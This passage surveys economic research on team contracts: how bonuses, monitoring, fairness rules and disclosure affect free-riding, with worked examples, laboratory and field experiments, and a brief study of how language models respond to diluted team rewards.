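Babaioff and colleagues ask how the best group changes as the project becomes more valuable. As before, each member completes a task with probability 3/4 if they work, at an effort cost of 1, and with probability 1/4 if they shirk. A success is worth V.

If the project needs both tasks, the principal's payoffs are:

- V/16 if she pays nobody
- 3V/16 − 1.5 if she pays one member a bonus of 8
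- 9V/16 − 3 if she pays both members 2.67 each

She pays nobody if V is below 6 and both members if it is above 6, so paying only one is never best. If one completed task is enough, as with the two engineers looking for the same fault, she pays nobody when V is below about 5.8, one engineer when V is between about 5.8 and about 103, and both when V is higher.

Each threshold is the added expected pay divided by the added chance of success. When both tasks are needed, motivating one member costs 1.5 in expected pay and raises the chance of success by 2/16, which is 12 per unit. Motivating both costs 3 and raises the chance by 8/16, which is 6 per unit, so she motivates both or neither. When one task is enough, motivating the first member costs about 5.8 per unit. Motivating the second raises the expected wage bill from 2.17 to 15 but adds only 2/16 to the chance of success, which is about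 103 per unit.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that both patterns hold for any number of identical members. If every task is needed, the principal jumps from paying nobody to paying everybody at a single value of V. If one is enough, she adds members one by one as V rises. They suggest testing this on real organizations, since a small change in a project's value should cause large swings in the size of teams with complementary efforts and only gradual changes in other teams. But the single jump occurs only if the complementarity is strong enough to outweigh the extra pay that members collect because a larger team succeeds more often.

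### The loss from hidden effort

A principal who could see effort would choose the group with the highest total payoff, so she would hire the second engineer whenever V exceeded 8. When V is between 8 and 103, he stays idle only because nobody can see whether he works.

Babaioff and colleagues measure this loss by the "price of unobservability". For each V, they divide the total payoff when the principal can see effort by the total payoff when she can't. The price is the largest of these ratios over all V, which is about 1.46 for the two engineers and 3.67 when both tasks are needed. They also define a version for the principal's own payoff.

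In the benchmark model, with c = 1 and α = 1/2, the formula gives a price of 2^(n−1) + 1/2 for n members. The table also shows how valuable a success must be for full effort to be worthwhile.

| Members | For the total payoff | For a principal who counts on trust | For a principal who wants a guarantee | Price of unobservability, with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 6.86 | 16 | 4.5 |
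| 4 | 4.27 | 8.53 | 32 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 10.01 | 20.02 | 2,048 | 512.5 |

For example, if a good hire is worth just under 8.53, the principal leaves the four employees in the hiring example unmotivated, and the total payoff is about 0.53 instead of a possible 4.53. Above 8.53, she pays everyone and the loss disappears. The price measures the loss at the worst possible project value, so a project worth ten times as much may lose nothing.

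The price has no upper limit when efforts are complementary, and is at most twice the number of members when they are substitutable. In *Combinatorial Agency of Threshold Functions*, Jain and Parkes (2011) show that for projects requiring a minimum number of tasks, the price for the total payoff is at most 2 if that minimum is one, and unbounded if it is higher.

Babaioff and colleagues conclude that a principal should be more willing to invest in monitoring when efforts are complementary. Gershkov and Winter found that substitutable efforts require closer monitoring, but they assumed that everyone must work. When efforts are substitutable, a principal who can leave people out doesn't need to monitor a second engineer, because she can choose not to hire him.

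### When the better worker is left out

If effort is visible, the principal never hires someone over a colleague who would add more to any group at the same cost. This can change when effort is hidden. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, a success is worth 200, effort costs 1, and the chances of success are as follows.

| Who works | Chance of success | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 95% | 189 |
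| Member 2 or member 3 alone | 1% | 1 |
| Members 1 and 2 | 95.01% | negative |
| Members 1 and 3 | 99.01% | 172 |
| Members 2 and 3 | 99% | 196 |

Member 1 is more productive than member 2, whether he works alone or with member 3, but the principal prefers to pay members 2 and 3. Member 3 knows that a team with member 1 would succeed 95% of the time without his effort, so he needs a bonus of about 25 to work. With member 2, he is indispensable and works for a bonus of about 1.02. A member's value therefore depends on both what he adds himself and how much he makes others' effort matter. Babaioff and colleagues show that someone who is better in both respects always has priority.

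Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, find cases where a principal gains by asking people to do less, even though their effort costs her nothing. Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal. A volunteer succeeds 30% of the time alone, a paid member with an effort cost of 0.2 succeeds 80% of the time alone, and together they succeed 85% of the time. If the volunteer stays at home, the paid member works for a bonus of 0.25 on success, and the principal keeps 0.6 on average. If the volunteer helps, the paid member needs a bonus of 0.36, because his effort adds less to the chance of success, and the principal keeps only 0.54. This can't happen when efforts are complementary, since the volunteer's help then lowers the bonus his colleagues need.

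### How far apart the two goals can be

A government agency or a charity may care more about the total payoff than about what it keeps. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2025), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*, compare the highest total payoff with the highest payoff a principal could keep. They consider only teams whose bonuses add up to no more than the value of a success, and assume that a project always fails if nobody works on it.

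The highest total payoff and the principal's highest payoff can differ a lot even when members' contributions don't affect one another. Suppose success is worth 1, and each of ten members can add 0.1 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.01. Each needs a bonus of 0.1 to work. If all ten work, the total payoff is 0.9, but the bonuses use up the whole value of the success. The principal does best by paying five, which leaves her 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each member collects his bonus whenever the project succeeds, even when it succeeds thanks to his colleagues, so adding a member raises the expected cost of all the existing bonuses. The ratio of the two payoffs is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and it approaches 4 in larger teams of this type.

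With substitutable efforts, the ratio is at most 5. To show this, we can take the affordable team with the highest total payoff and express its members' bonuses as shares of the success.

1. Suppose one member's share is more than half. The others' shares then add up to less than half. Without him, the others need even smaller bonuses, so the principal could hire just them and keep at least half of what they produce.
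2. She could instead hire only the expensive member. He would earn no rent, because he can't succeed by luck, so she would keep the whole total payoff from his work.
3. The original total payoff is at most the sum of what these two teams would produce separately. It is therefore at most 2 + 1 = 3 times her best payoff.
4. Suppose instead that nobody's share is more than half. Add members to a first group until the next one would take its shares above half. That next member forms a second group on his own, and the rest form a third, whose shares also add up to less than half. By the same reasoning, the total payoff is at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 times her best payoff.

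A principal who pursues only her own payoff therefore still achieves at least a fifth of the best affordable total. This is far more reassuring than a price of unobservability that can grow with the number of members, but the comparison is less demanding because it excludes teams that no principal could pay for from the proceeds of success.

With complementary efforts, there is no such limit. In the earlier example with chances of 0, 30% and 90%, an effort cost of 0.29 leaves the principal 0.03 of a total payoff of 0.32, and her share falls to zero as the cost approaches 0.3. Below 0.3 nothing is wasted, because she still pays both members and they receive the rest of the payoff. The waste begins above 0.3, when she stops paying them.

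*Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) adds a cap on total bonuses and treats the principal's payoff, the total payoff and the chance of success as separate goals. In the first example of this kind, with chances of 60% and 90%, a cap of half the value of a success would make motivating one member the best choice for all three goals, because motivating two takes bonuses worth two thirds of that value.

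### Searching for the best team

If members are identical, the principal only has to decide how many to pay, but if they differ, she has to compare groups, and 30 people can form more than a billion. For large teams, she needs a "fast" method, which here means one that runs in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of members.

In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022) explain why choosing whom to motivate is difficult. The chance of success may follow a simple pattern even when the principal's payoff doesn't. In their first example, each extra worker raises the chance of success, but the principal's payoff rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.3. She can't judge a worker separately from the group, because adding him changes everyone else's bonus.

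Their method for substitutable efforts searches for a team that is provably good enough, rather than the best one. Let F be the best team's chance of success, which the method can approximate by trying a range of values. Suppose that no single person contributes much of F.

1. Give each person an imaginary price of ½ × √(c_i × F), and find the group with the highest chance of success after subtracting its members' prices. The best team's prices add up to at most half of F, so this group's chance of success is at least F/2. Everyone in it adds at least his price.
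2. The group may be too large to pay for. Remove people until its chance of success, G, is small enough that everyone left adds at least √(2 × c_i × G).
3. A person who adds m_i needs a bonus of c_i/m_i, which by step 2 is at most m_i/(2G). With substitutable efforts, the m_i add up to no more than G. The bonuses therefore add up to at most half the value of a success, and the principal keeps at least half of G.

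With the ten independent members, F is 0.5 and each price is about 0.035. Everyone adds 0.1, so the first step selects all ten, but hiring them all would leave the principal nothing. The condition in step 2 is 0.1 ≥ √(0.02 × G), which holds once G falls to 0.5, leaving five members, the best team. In the general proof, the method removes far more people to be safe, reducing G to F/32 or less. In case one person is very important, the method also checks what the principal would get by hiring each person alone.

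The original guarantee, for a method that could only look up P(S) for one group at a time, was 1/643 of the best payoff. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) raised this to 1/6.1 by also guessing the best team's total bonuses. Two months later, *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 1/2.3, or 43%, with a method that repeatedly removes members from a team and refills it. These guarantees are for the worst case, so a method may do much better on an ordinary team.

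The table shows the share of the best payoff that fast methods are guaranteed to reach. In the third row, a team can follow any one of several plans, and each member adds a fixed amount under each plan. In the fourth row, two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they would achieve separately.

| How efforts combine | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Each member adds a fixed amount | Any share below 100% | Exactly 100% |
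| Substitutable | 43% | Above 70%, by looking up chances |
| Best of several plans | A fixed share, if the method can also use imaginary prices | A fixed share, by looking up chances |
| Two groups never beat their sum | 1/n | Much more than 1/√n |
| Complementary | No general guarantee | Any fixed share |

The limits in the first, second and last rows assume P is not equal to NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have no fast solution. The 70% limit comes from *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023). Dütting, Ezra and colleagues show that even with imaginary prices, a method can't get arbitrarily close to 100% when efforts are substitutable.

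Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani examine cases between the first two rows. If the members belong to separate departments and only the best few workers in each department count, fast methods can get as close to the best payoff as the principal likes. Fast methods can no longer do this if members have to be matched with jobs and the team always uses the best matching. Dismissing one person can then set off a chain of reassignments, so what that person adds depends on everybody else.

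The last row of the table covers complementary efforts of every possible form, so its bleak result need not apply to the kind of team that Winter studied. If the project succeeds only if every task is completed, and effort costs are equal, Babaioff and colleagues show that the principal can rank members by how many times more likely each is to complete his task when he works than when he shirks. The best team always consists of the top k members in this ranking, for some k from 0 to n, so the principal has only n + 1 teams to compare.

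### When the principal knows more than the members

*Transparency in Team Contracts* also studies what a principal should tell her team if she knows more than they do about what the project needs. When efforts are substitutes, telling them everything gets her at least three quarters of what she could get from the best combination of bonuses and selective disclosure. Once everyone is informed, some members may turn out to matter little and become expensive to motivate, but she can leave them out, which makes the others cheaper.

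When efforts are complementary, the principal can lose all her profit by telling the members which of them is better suited to the project. Suppose the project is certain to succeed if both members work. If only one works, it succeeds with probability 0.38 if he is the better suited of the two, and fails otherwise. The principal knows who is better suited, while the members consider each equally likely. Effort costs each member 0.39.

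If she tells the members which of them is better suited, that member needs a bonus of 0.39 and the other needs 0.63, which together exceed the value of a success. Getting the better-suited member to work alone would take a bonus of 1.03, which is also too much, so she pays nobody. If she says nothing, each member thinks he adds 0.81 on average and works for a bonus of 0.48, which leaves her about 0.04. Secrecy therefore allows a project with a total payoff of 0.22 to go ahead. Leaving one member out wouldn't achieve this, because the project needs them both.

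### What fair pay costs

Paying each member only what he needs to make an effort can give larger bonuses to members who contribute less. In an example from *Fair Team Contracts*, member 1's effort adds 0.5 to the chance of success and member 2's adds 0.25, and effort costs each of them 0.05. Member 1 therefore needs a bonus of 0.1, while member 2 needs 0.2.

*Fair Team Contracts* proposes a test in which two members imagine exchanging bonuses, and everyone then reconsiders whether to work. Pay is fair if no such exchange would make either of the two better off. Suppose member 1's bonus is 0.1 and member 2's is 0.2. If they exchanged bonuses, member 2 would stop working, and member 1 would collect 0.2 half the time. That averages 0.1, which is more than the 0.075 he expects now, so he has a justified complaint. Raising his bonus to 0.133 removes the complaint, because he then expects 0.1 with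 or without the exchange.

| Rule | Bonus of member 1 | Bonus of member 2 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| No envy after an exchange | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Equal pay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

With substitutable efforts, the cheapest fair pay scheme always sets a minimum bonus and gives anyone who needs more exactly what he needs. Apart from at most one person, no member gets more than twice as much as another. The principal's best fair payoff is at most about 1.445 times her best payoff under equal pay, so a firm that chooses equal pay for its simplicity gives up less than a third of the best fair payoff.

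In the example, the total payoff is 0.65 under all three rules as long as both members work. But under equal pay, the principal gets 0.45 whether she pays both members or only member 1, and paying only member 1 lowers the total payoff to 0.45. If member 2 needed a slightly larger bonus, the principal would leave him out. An equal-pay rule can therefore harm the member who would be paid most without it, because the principal may drop him to avoid paying his colleague the same amount.

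In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman and colleagues find that equal pay makes the search for a team easier when each member adds a fixed amount, but leaves it as hard as before with other technologies. With fixed contributions, the principal can find the exact optimum by trying each possible bonus and hiring the largest contributors among those willing to work for it. They also show that the possible loss from equal pay is much larger in the fourth row of the earlier table, where it can grow in proportion to √n.

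The exchange test would rule out Winter's unequal bonuses for identical members. If a member with a bonus of 2 swapped it for his colleague's 4, both would still work and he would be better off. *Fair Team Contracts* deals with substitutable efforts, for which fairness and a guarantee don't conflict in this way.

### Which results rely on trust

Babaioff and colleagues let the principal suggest an equilibrium to the members, and Dütting, Ezra and colleagues judge a contract by its best equilibrium. Both therefore assume partial implementation, as do the later results on total payoff, equal pay and disclosure.

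When members' efforts are substitutes and each member only chooses whether to work, it makes little difference whether the principal plans for the best equilibrium or the worst, because the bonuses that permit effort also guarantee it. When members choose among several actions, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) gives a fast method for finding a contract under which every equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed share of the best payoff.

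With complementary efforts, the choice of whom to pay can depend on trust. In the earlier example, the chance of success is 0, 30% or 90% when neither, one or both of the two members work. If effort costs 0.2, a principal who counts on the members to trust each other pays them 0.33 each and keeps 0.3. To guarantee that both work, she would have to pay them 0.67 and 0.33, which leaves her nothing. She does better by paying only one member 0.67 and keeping 0.1. Guarding against mistrust therefore changes who works as well as who gets the money, and reduces the total payoff from 0.5 to 0.1.

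*Algorithmic Contract Design for Teams* (2026), a tutorial at the ACM EC conference on economics and computation, describes the field as combining choosing a team with preventing free-riding. Its outline lists these research directions: members with many possible actions, budget limits, fairness rules, goals other than the principal's payoff, and broader kinds of equilibrium. The list does not include Winter's requirement that the only equilibrium be the one in which everyone works.

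## Evidence from experiments and workplaces

Unequal bonuses work in Winter's model because team members care only about their own payoffs and trust one another to respond to money. Real people might resent a colleague's larger bonus, or doubt that it will make the colleague work. A laboratory experiment can test directly whether they do, because the experimenter sets the cost of effort and sees who works.

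### Unequal pay in three-person teams

Goerg and colleagues, whose two production tables appeared earlier, ran their experiment at the University of Bonn in 2007 with 105 participants, mostly undergraduates. Working cost a participant 90, and each participant received a fixed rate for every unit the team produced. In some three-person teams everyone had a rate of 4, while in others the rates were 3, 4 and 5, assigned at random, so the total was 12 in both cases. Members knew one another's rates and decided at the same time whether to work. They played once, and then five more times with the same teammates.

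With complementary efforts, a member needs a rate of 4.5 to work alone, 3.6 to work alongside one colleague and about 2.57 to work alongside two. Selfish members will therefore all work if their rates are 5, 4 and 3, but might not if each has a rate of 4. With substitutable efforts, the threshold rises as more colleagues work, so the member with a rate of 3 should shirk when the other two work.

| Percentage of decisions to work | Rate of 3 | Rate of 4 | Rate of 5 | All members |
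|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary efforts, unequal rates | 88.9 | 88.9 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| Complementary efforts, equal rates | – | 72.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Substitutable efforts, unequal rates | 22.2 | 81.9 | 91.7 | 65.3 |

(The 2009 version of the study has no teams with substitutable efforts and equal rates.)

The lowest-paid members' behavior is the most informative. They faced the same inequality in the first and third rows, yet they worked 89% of the time in the first and 22% in the third. The value of their effort can explain that difference, but resentment can't. In the first row they shirked only eight times, and in five of those cases shirking was the best choice given what they expected their colleagues to do.

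The advantage of unequal over equal pay is less certain. It was 10 percentage points in the first round and nearly 20 over all six, but only 12 teams had unequal rates and 11 had equal ones. If the pay scheme made no difference, a six-round gap this large would still arise about 6% of the time. Participants' expectations of one another do support Winter's explanation. With unequal rates, 83% expected both colleagues to work, compared with 62% with equal rates. Equal pay made cooperation harder to predict but didn't prevent it, since three of the equally paid teams worked fully in every round.

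Goerg and colleagues had reason to expect less effort than they observed. Envy matters most in the best-paid member, because the guarantee starts with him. If he works while the others shirk, he gets 5 × 40 − 90 = 110 and they get 120 and 160. If he shirks too, he gets only 100, but nobody is ahead of him. He prefers to shirk if each unit by which a colleague is ahead bothers him more than a sixth as much as losing a unit himself, and joint shirking is then an equilibrium again. In the experiment, members in this position worked 97% of the time.

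Participants earned about 7 euros on average and drew their positions by lot, which is one of the fairest ways to assign unequal pay. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow the incentives in a ranking, but not that they would accept a ranking if a manager chose the order.

### Choosing between equality and safety

*Social Preferences and Strategic Uncertainty* (Cabrales, Miniaci and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants chose their contracts. The researchers recruited 216 students at the University of Alicante, and most results come from the 72 who took part in the main version. Over 24 rounds, these students chose between ways of dividing money, which revealed how much they cared about inequality. Over another 24, they chose contracts in pairs and then decided whether to work. In the last 24, some acted as principals who competed to attract pairs.

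In the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, working cost each team member 10. Members received their full bonuses if both worked, a quarter if only one did, and nothing if neither did. A selfish member therefore needed a bonus of at least 13.33 to work if his colleague also worked, and at least 40 if his colleague did not. One kind of contract offered both members about 13.33. The other offered one of them far more, so that he would work whatever his colleague did. The bonuses varied around these figures because the researchers also calculated them for people who care about fairness.

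The choices of the lower-paid member show how he weighed the two concerns, because his own bonus was similar under both kinds. The guarantee made his colleague much richer but also more dependable. When both kinds were available, he chose the guarantee 68% of the time in the second phase and 76% in the third. Principals offered it 75% of the time. (The better-paid member nearly always chose it, as one would expect.)

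The guarantee also produced more effort, as these results from the market phase show.

| Contract | Both work | One works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to guarantee effort | 61.0% | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| Built to permit effort | 29.7% | 27.9% | 42.3% |

When both kinds of contract were available, principals who offered the guarantee earned an average of 95.4 pesetas, compared with 30.1 for those who offered the more equal contract, partly because more pairs chose the guarantee. With the bonuses that selfish members would need and an average project value of 125, a single pair would bring the principal about 50 under the guarantee and 36 under the other contract. The guarantee would earn more per pair even though it costs twice as much in bonuses when both members work.

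Members switched between the better-paid and worse-paid positions from round to round, so they might have tolerated inequality because it would even out. Cabrales and colleagues checked this by fixing the positions for a whole session. Contract choices barely changed, and effort was similar as long as both members chose a contract before learning whose choice would count. An earlier experiment, *Inequality or Strategic Uncertainty?* (Lopez-Pintado, Ponti and Winter, 2006), also found that unequal rewards seemed to raise productivity. Participants departed from the theory in ways that reflected concern for others and reciprocity.

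Fairness still mattered when all the available contracts were of the same kind, with more inequality-averse people choosing less unequal contracts and members tending to work for principals with similar tastes. A firm that insists on equal pay may therefore attract people who value it. A theory that assumes a fixed set of members leaves out this effect.

### How much extra to pay

About 40% of the time, contracts designed to guarantee effort failed to get both members to work. In the second phase, the better-paid member worked 92% of the time but the other only 62%.

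Dislike of inequality may be one reason, and the size of the bonus may be another. Winter's scheme pays the lower-ranked member barely enough to work if he is certain that his colleague will work. If he thinks his colleague works 92% of the time, a selfish member needs a bonus of 14.08 rather than 13.33. In the Bonn experiment, the lowest-paid member received 17% more than the minimum and worked much more often. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but a principal would be unwise to assume that the theory's "tiny extra" is enough in practice.

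The necessary margin grows with the team. The cheapest pay scheme that guarantees effort pays the least to the member who has to trust the most colleagues, so small doubts about each of them add up. In the benchmark model, the lowest-paid member needs 2 if colleagues are certain to work. If each colleague works with probability 92%, that member needs 2.08 in a team of two and 2.89 in a team of ten.

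### Resentment in a real workplace

The strongest evidence against unequal pay comes from a field experiment. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani hired 378 Indian manufacturing workers for about a month, in groups of three. In some groups, all members received the same daily wage, while in others, wages depended on each worker's initial productivity. The researchers compared workers who earned the same amount in equal and unequal groups to separate the effect of a colleague's wage from the effect of a worker's own.

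Workers who earned less than their colleagues produced 0.45 standard deviations less than workers on the same wage in groups with equal pay. Their attendance was also 18 percentage points lower, even though they would have been paid just for turning up. Unequally paid groups also cooperated less well when doing so would have benefited their own members. These effects largely disappeared where workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more.

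That last finding is a problem for Winter's ranking, which deliberately pays identical people differently, so no difference in output can justify the inequality. Resentment also has more time to grow during a month at work than during an hour in a laboratory.

But these were flat daily wages, so a resentful worker lost no pay by producing less, whereas a team member with a bonus would lose part of his expected pay. The groups also had no joint output to reward, so paying one worker more couldn't assure the others that his effort would make theirs worthwhile. The experiment therefore measures the harm from unequal pay but not the benefit that Winter claims for it.

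The earlier example of an envious member showed that a little resentment can make the lower-paid member shirk. The principal could prevent this by raising that member's bonus, and in the two-member benchmark the ranking would remain cheaper than an equal guarantee until resentment doubled that member's effort cost. A principal may therefore still prefer unequal bonuses after allowing for resentment, but could lose a great deal by underestimating it.

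Other laboratory evidence on colleagues' pay is mixed. Goerg and colleagues mention an experiment by Charness and Kuhn in which workers differed in productivity and hardly reacted to a co-worker's wage. In another, by Abeler and colleagues, paying equal wages to people who worked unequally hard caused effort to collapse over time. Both results are consistent with people objecting to pay that doesn't match contributions, rather than to inequality as such.

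How members get the larger bonus also matters. In Winter's scheme they know their positions before they start, so they have nothing to compete for. The laboratory experiment in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?* (Dutcher, 2024) found that competitive bonuses generally do worse than non-competitive ones. A larger prize doesn't increase effort enough to make up for the help that members stop giving one another. A principal who let members compete for the top position could therefore lose more than she gained from the ranking.

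### Teams stuck at low effort

A guarantee is worth paying for only if teams might otherwise settle on low effort, as many do in the laboratory. Cooper and Brandts, in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups of "employees" in a weak-link game, where everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. When the bonus for coordinating was small relative to the cost of effort, most groups settled on low effort. Brandts (2009) points out in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* that escaping low effort requires the different parts of an organization to change together.

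Suppose that each unit of effort costs an employee 5, and that each of four employees receives a bonus of 6 for every unit of the lowest effort in the team. If all four do one more unit, each gains 1. If anyone doesn't, those who did lose 5. An employee should therefore do the extra unit only if he is at least 83% sure that the other three will. Raising the bonus to 10 lowers this threshold to 50%, and raising it to 14 lowers it to 36%. No bonus can guarantee effort, because one employee can't raise the team's lowest effort alone.

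Cooper and Brandts found that a higher bonus improved coordination, but that a large increase worked no better than a small one. A larger increase should help more, according to the calculation above. A plausible reason it didn't is that everybody sees the increase at the same moment, which gives them an occasion to change together whatever its size. When Cooper and Brandts later reduced the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

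If these results carry over to the teams in this literature, a principal may need to guarantee effort only temporarily. In the two-member benchmark, guaranteeing effort on ten projects costs her 60. If she guaranteed it on the first two and then cut both bonuses to 2.2, she would pay 12 for those two and 35.2 for the other eight, or 47.2 in total. The lower bonuses would allow effort without guaranteeing it, but by then each member would have seen his colleague work.

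This depends on the team staying together. In the Alicante experiment, pairs changed every round, and cooperation under the cheaper contracts declined with experience. In the market phase, both members worked under those contracts in 37% of cases in the first twelve rounds and 22% in the last twelve. Effort under the guarantee also fell, from 66% to 56%. In the Bonn experiment, where teams stayed together, effort in the unequally paid teams showed no clear trend. A firm with high staff turnover therefore has more reason to keep paying for the guarantee.

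Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, studied the punctuality bonus mentioned at the beginning. They compared airports where Continental's own staff handled its flights with airports where outside contractors, who didn't get the bonus, did the work. Punctuality improved more at the airports with Continental's own staff. Holmström's diluted shares alone would suggest little improvement, since a single employee could hardly affect the airline's national ranking. Knez and Simester's explanation is that employees monitored one another in small local groups, where one late worker can delay a whole flight. The bonus was equal for everyone, so the case supports joint rewards but doesn't test unequal ones.

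### When a pay rise removes a threat

A member who can see his colleague's effort may work because shirking would make the colleague shirk too. Winter predicted that a pay rise could remove this incentive. Two experiments in *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?* (Klor and colleagues, 2014) support this prediction.

In one experimental game, a team of two produces 50 units if nobody works, 70 if one member works and 100 if both do. A member who works pays 1,000, and member 2 sees whether member 1 worked before choosing. At first, member 1 receives 28 per unit and member 2 receives 43, and selfish members would both work. When the experimenter raises the rates to 31 and 60, member 2 gains by working whether or not member 1 does. Member 1 then gets 2,100 by working and 2,170 by shirking, so he should shirk, and output should fall from 100 to 70.

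*An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* (Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd, 2019) repeated this experiment with the same payoffs and 182 students in Iran. When member 1 moved first, they worked 54% of the time at the lower rates and less often at the higher ones, as predicted. But member 1 also worked less often at the higher rates when both members chose at the same time. The theory doesn't predict that fall, because member 1 should then shirk at either rate, so something besides the lost threat must have contributed.

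In the Iranian experiment, team output barely changed, at 75.3 units with the lower rates and 75.6 with the higher ones, because member 2 worked more when member 1 worked less. The principal paid about 28% more for almost the same output. Klor and colleagues had found instead that the whole team did worse.

Even at the lower rates, the threat that second members would respond to shirking by shirking themselves was weak. They worked 63% of the time after seeing effort and 45% of the time after seeing shirking, whereas selfish members would always have worked after seeing effort and never after seeing shirking. With those reactions, member 1 in the game above can expect about 1,490 from working and 1,650 from shirking, so a first member who guessed the reactions correctly would have shirked even before the pay rise. The very low bonuses Winter calculated for teams with visible effort depend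 on colleagues reliably punishing shirking, which many of these students didn't do.

Jalali and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment with 210 students in teams of three that lowered the cost of effort instead of raising the reward, and they again report a reversal. The details call for some caution because the article lists the Iranian students' payments in Israeli shekels, the currency one would expect in the original study.

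### Teammates in baseball

In *Interactions between Workers and the Technology of Production*, Gould and Winter (2009) looked for similar reactions among professional baseball players, using performance records from 1970 to 2003. A team usually needs several good hits in a row to score, so batters' efforts are complementary. Batting and pitching are closer to substitutes, since a team can win by scoring a lot or by preventing the other side from scoring.

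A baseball player's batting average rose when his teammates batted better and fell when his team's pitching was better. Pitchers did better alongside other good pitchers, but their team's batting had no effect on them. The negative effect of good pitching on batting is the most useful finding, because peer pressure or team spirit alone should have led good pitchers to inspire the batters too. The effect is consistent with a player trying less hard when his effort matters less to the result.

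Performance records don't measure effort, however. A batter may also do better because the pitcher fears the strong batter due up next and has to throw easier balls. The study supports the theory's account of how efforts interact, but it doesn't test its claims about bonuses, because players' contracts reward their own statistics.

### Language models in a team problem

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026) tested AI language models on Holmström's team problem. A model could take an immediate reward of 0.35 or pay a cost to uncover a hazard in its partner's task. The partners were scripted so that uncovering the hazard ensured a team success worth 1, of which the model received a fixed share. The model therefore gained from the effort only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost, or 45% at a cost of 0.1. Malenfant varied the share and used nine different costs,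 with 3,015 decisions for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched from mostly taking the reward to mostly uncovering the hazard within an average of 1.3, 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points of the predicted share, respectively. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 made the effort more than half the time at every share and cost. When taking the reward would have paid more, Fable 5 still made the effort in 97.9% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, even though Fable 5 could always identify which choice paid more. Some of the models' stated reasons gave priority to keeping the partner safe. Because the partners' behaviour was fixed, the experiment tests how effort responds to a diluted share, but not whether a model would trust another to work.

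### Schemes that still need a test

The newer schemes have hardly any direct evidence. There seems to be no published experiment on the secret rankings of Halac and colleagues, and ordinary pay secrecy is a poor substitute because it involves no announced odds. A simple test could use the two-member benchmark. Some pairs would learn that both members have a bonus of 2.8, while others would draw from the three-row lottery described earlier, with each bonus raised slightly. Many members would have nearly the same bonus in both cases, but only those in the lottery would have a reason to work whatever they expected their colleague to do. If they didn't work more often than the others, either the reasoning is too long for most people to follow or they don't trust the draw.

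Yuan's scheme, in which members choose between collaborating and monopolizing, would be just as easy to test. At its lowest cost, the second member has to be about 96% sure that the first will work. In the two experiments above, even the best-paid members, who gained by working whatever their colleagues did, worked only 92% of the time in one and 97% in the other. The version that pays 2.4 each requires 67% confidence, so it is more likely to succeed. Experiments could also test whether members fail to claim Park and Song's reward for exposing a shirker, or arrange an offence and split the money.

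The garment factories are only suggestive evidence for grouped monitoring, as mall rents are for Bernstein and Winter's ranking, because other motives could explain both. A laboratory experiment could test grouped monitoring without such motives. Four participants with effort costs of 1, 1, 2 and 2 could work in mixed pairs (1 with 2) or sorted pairs (1 with 1 and 2 with 2), with bonuses totaling 17 either way. Those bonuses would guarantee effort in the mixed pairs, which need 16, but not in the sorted pairs, which need 18.
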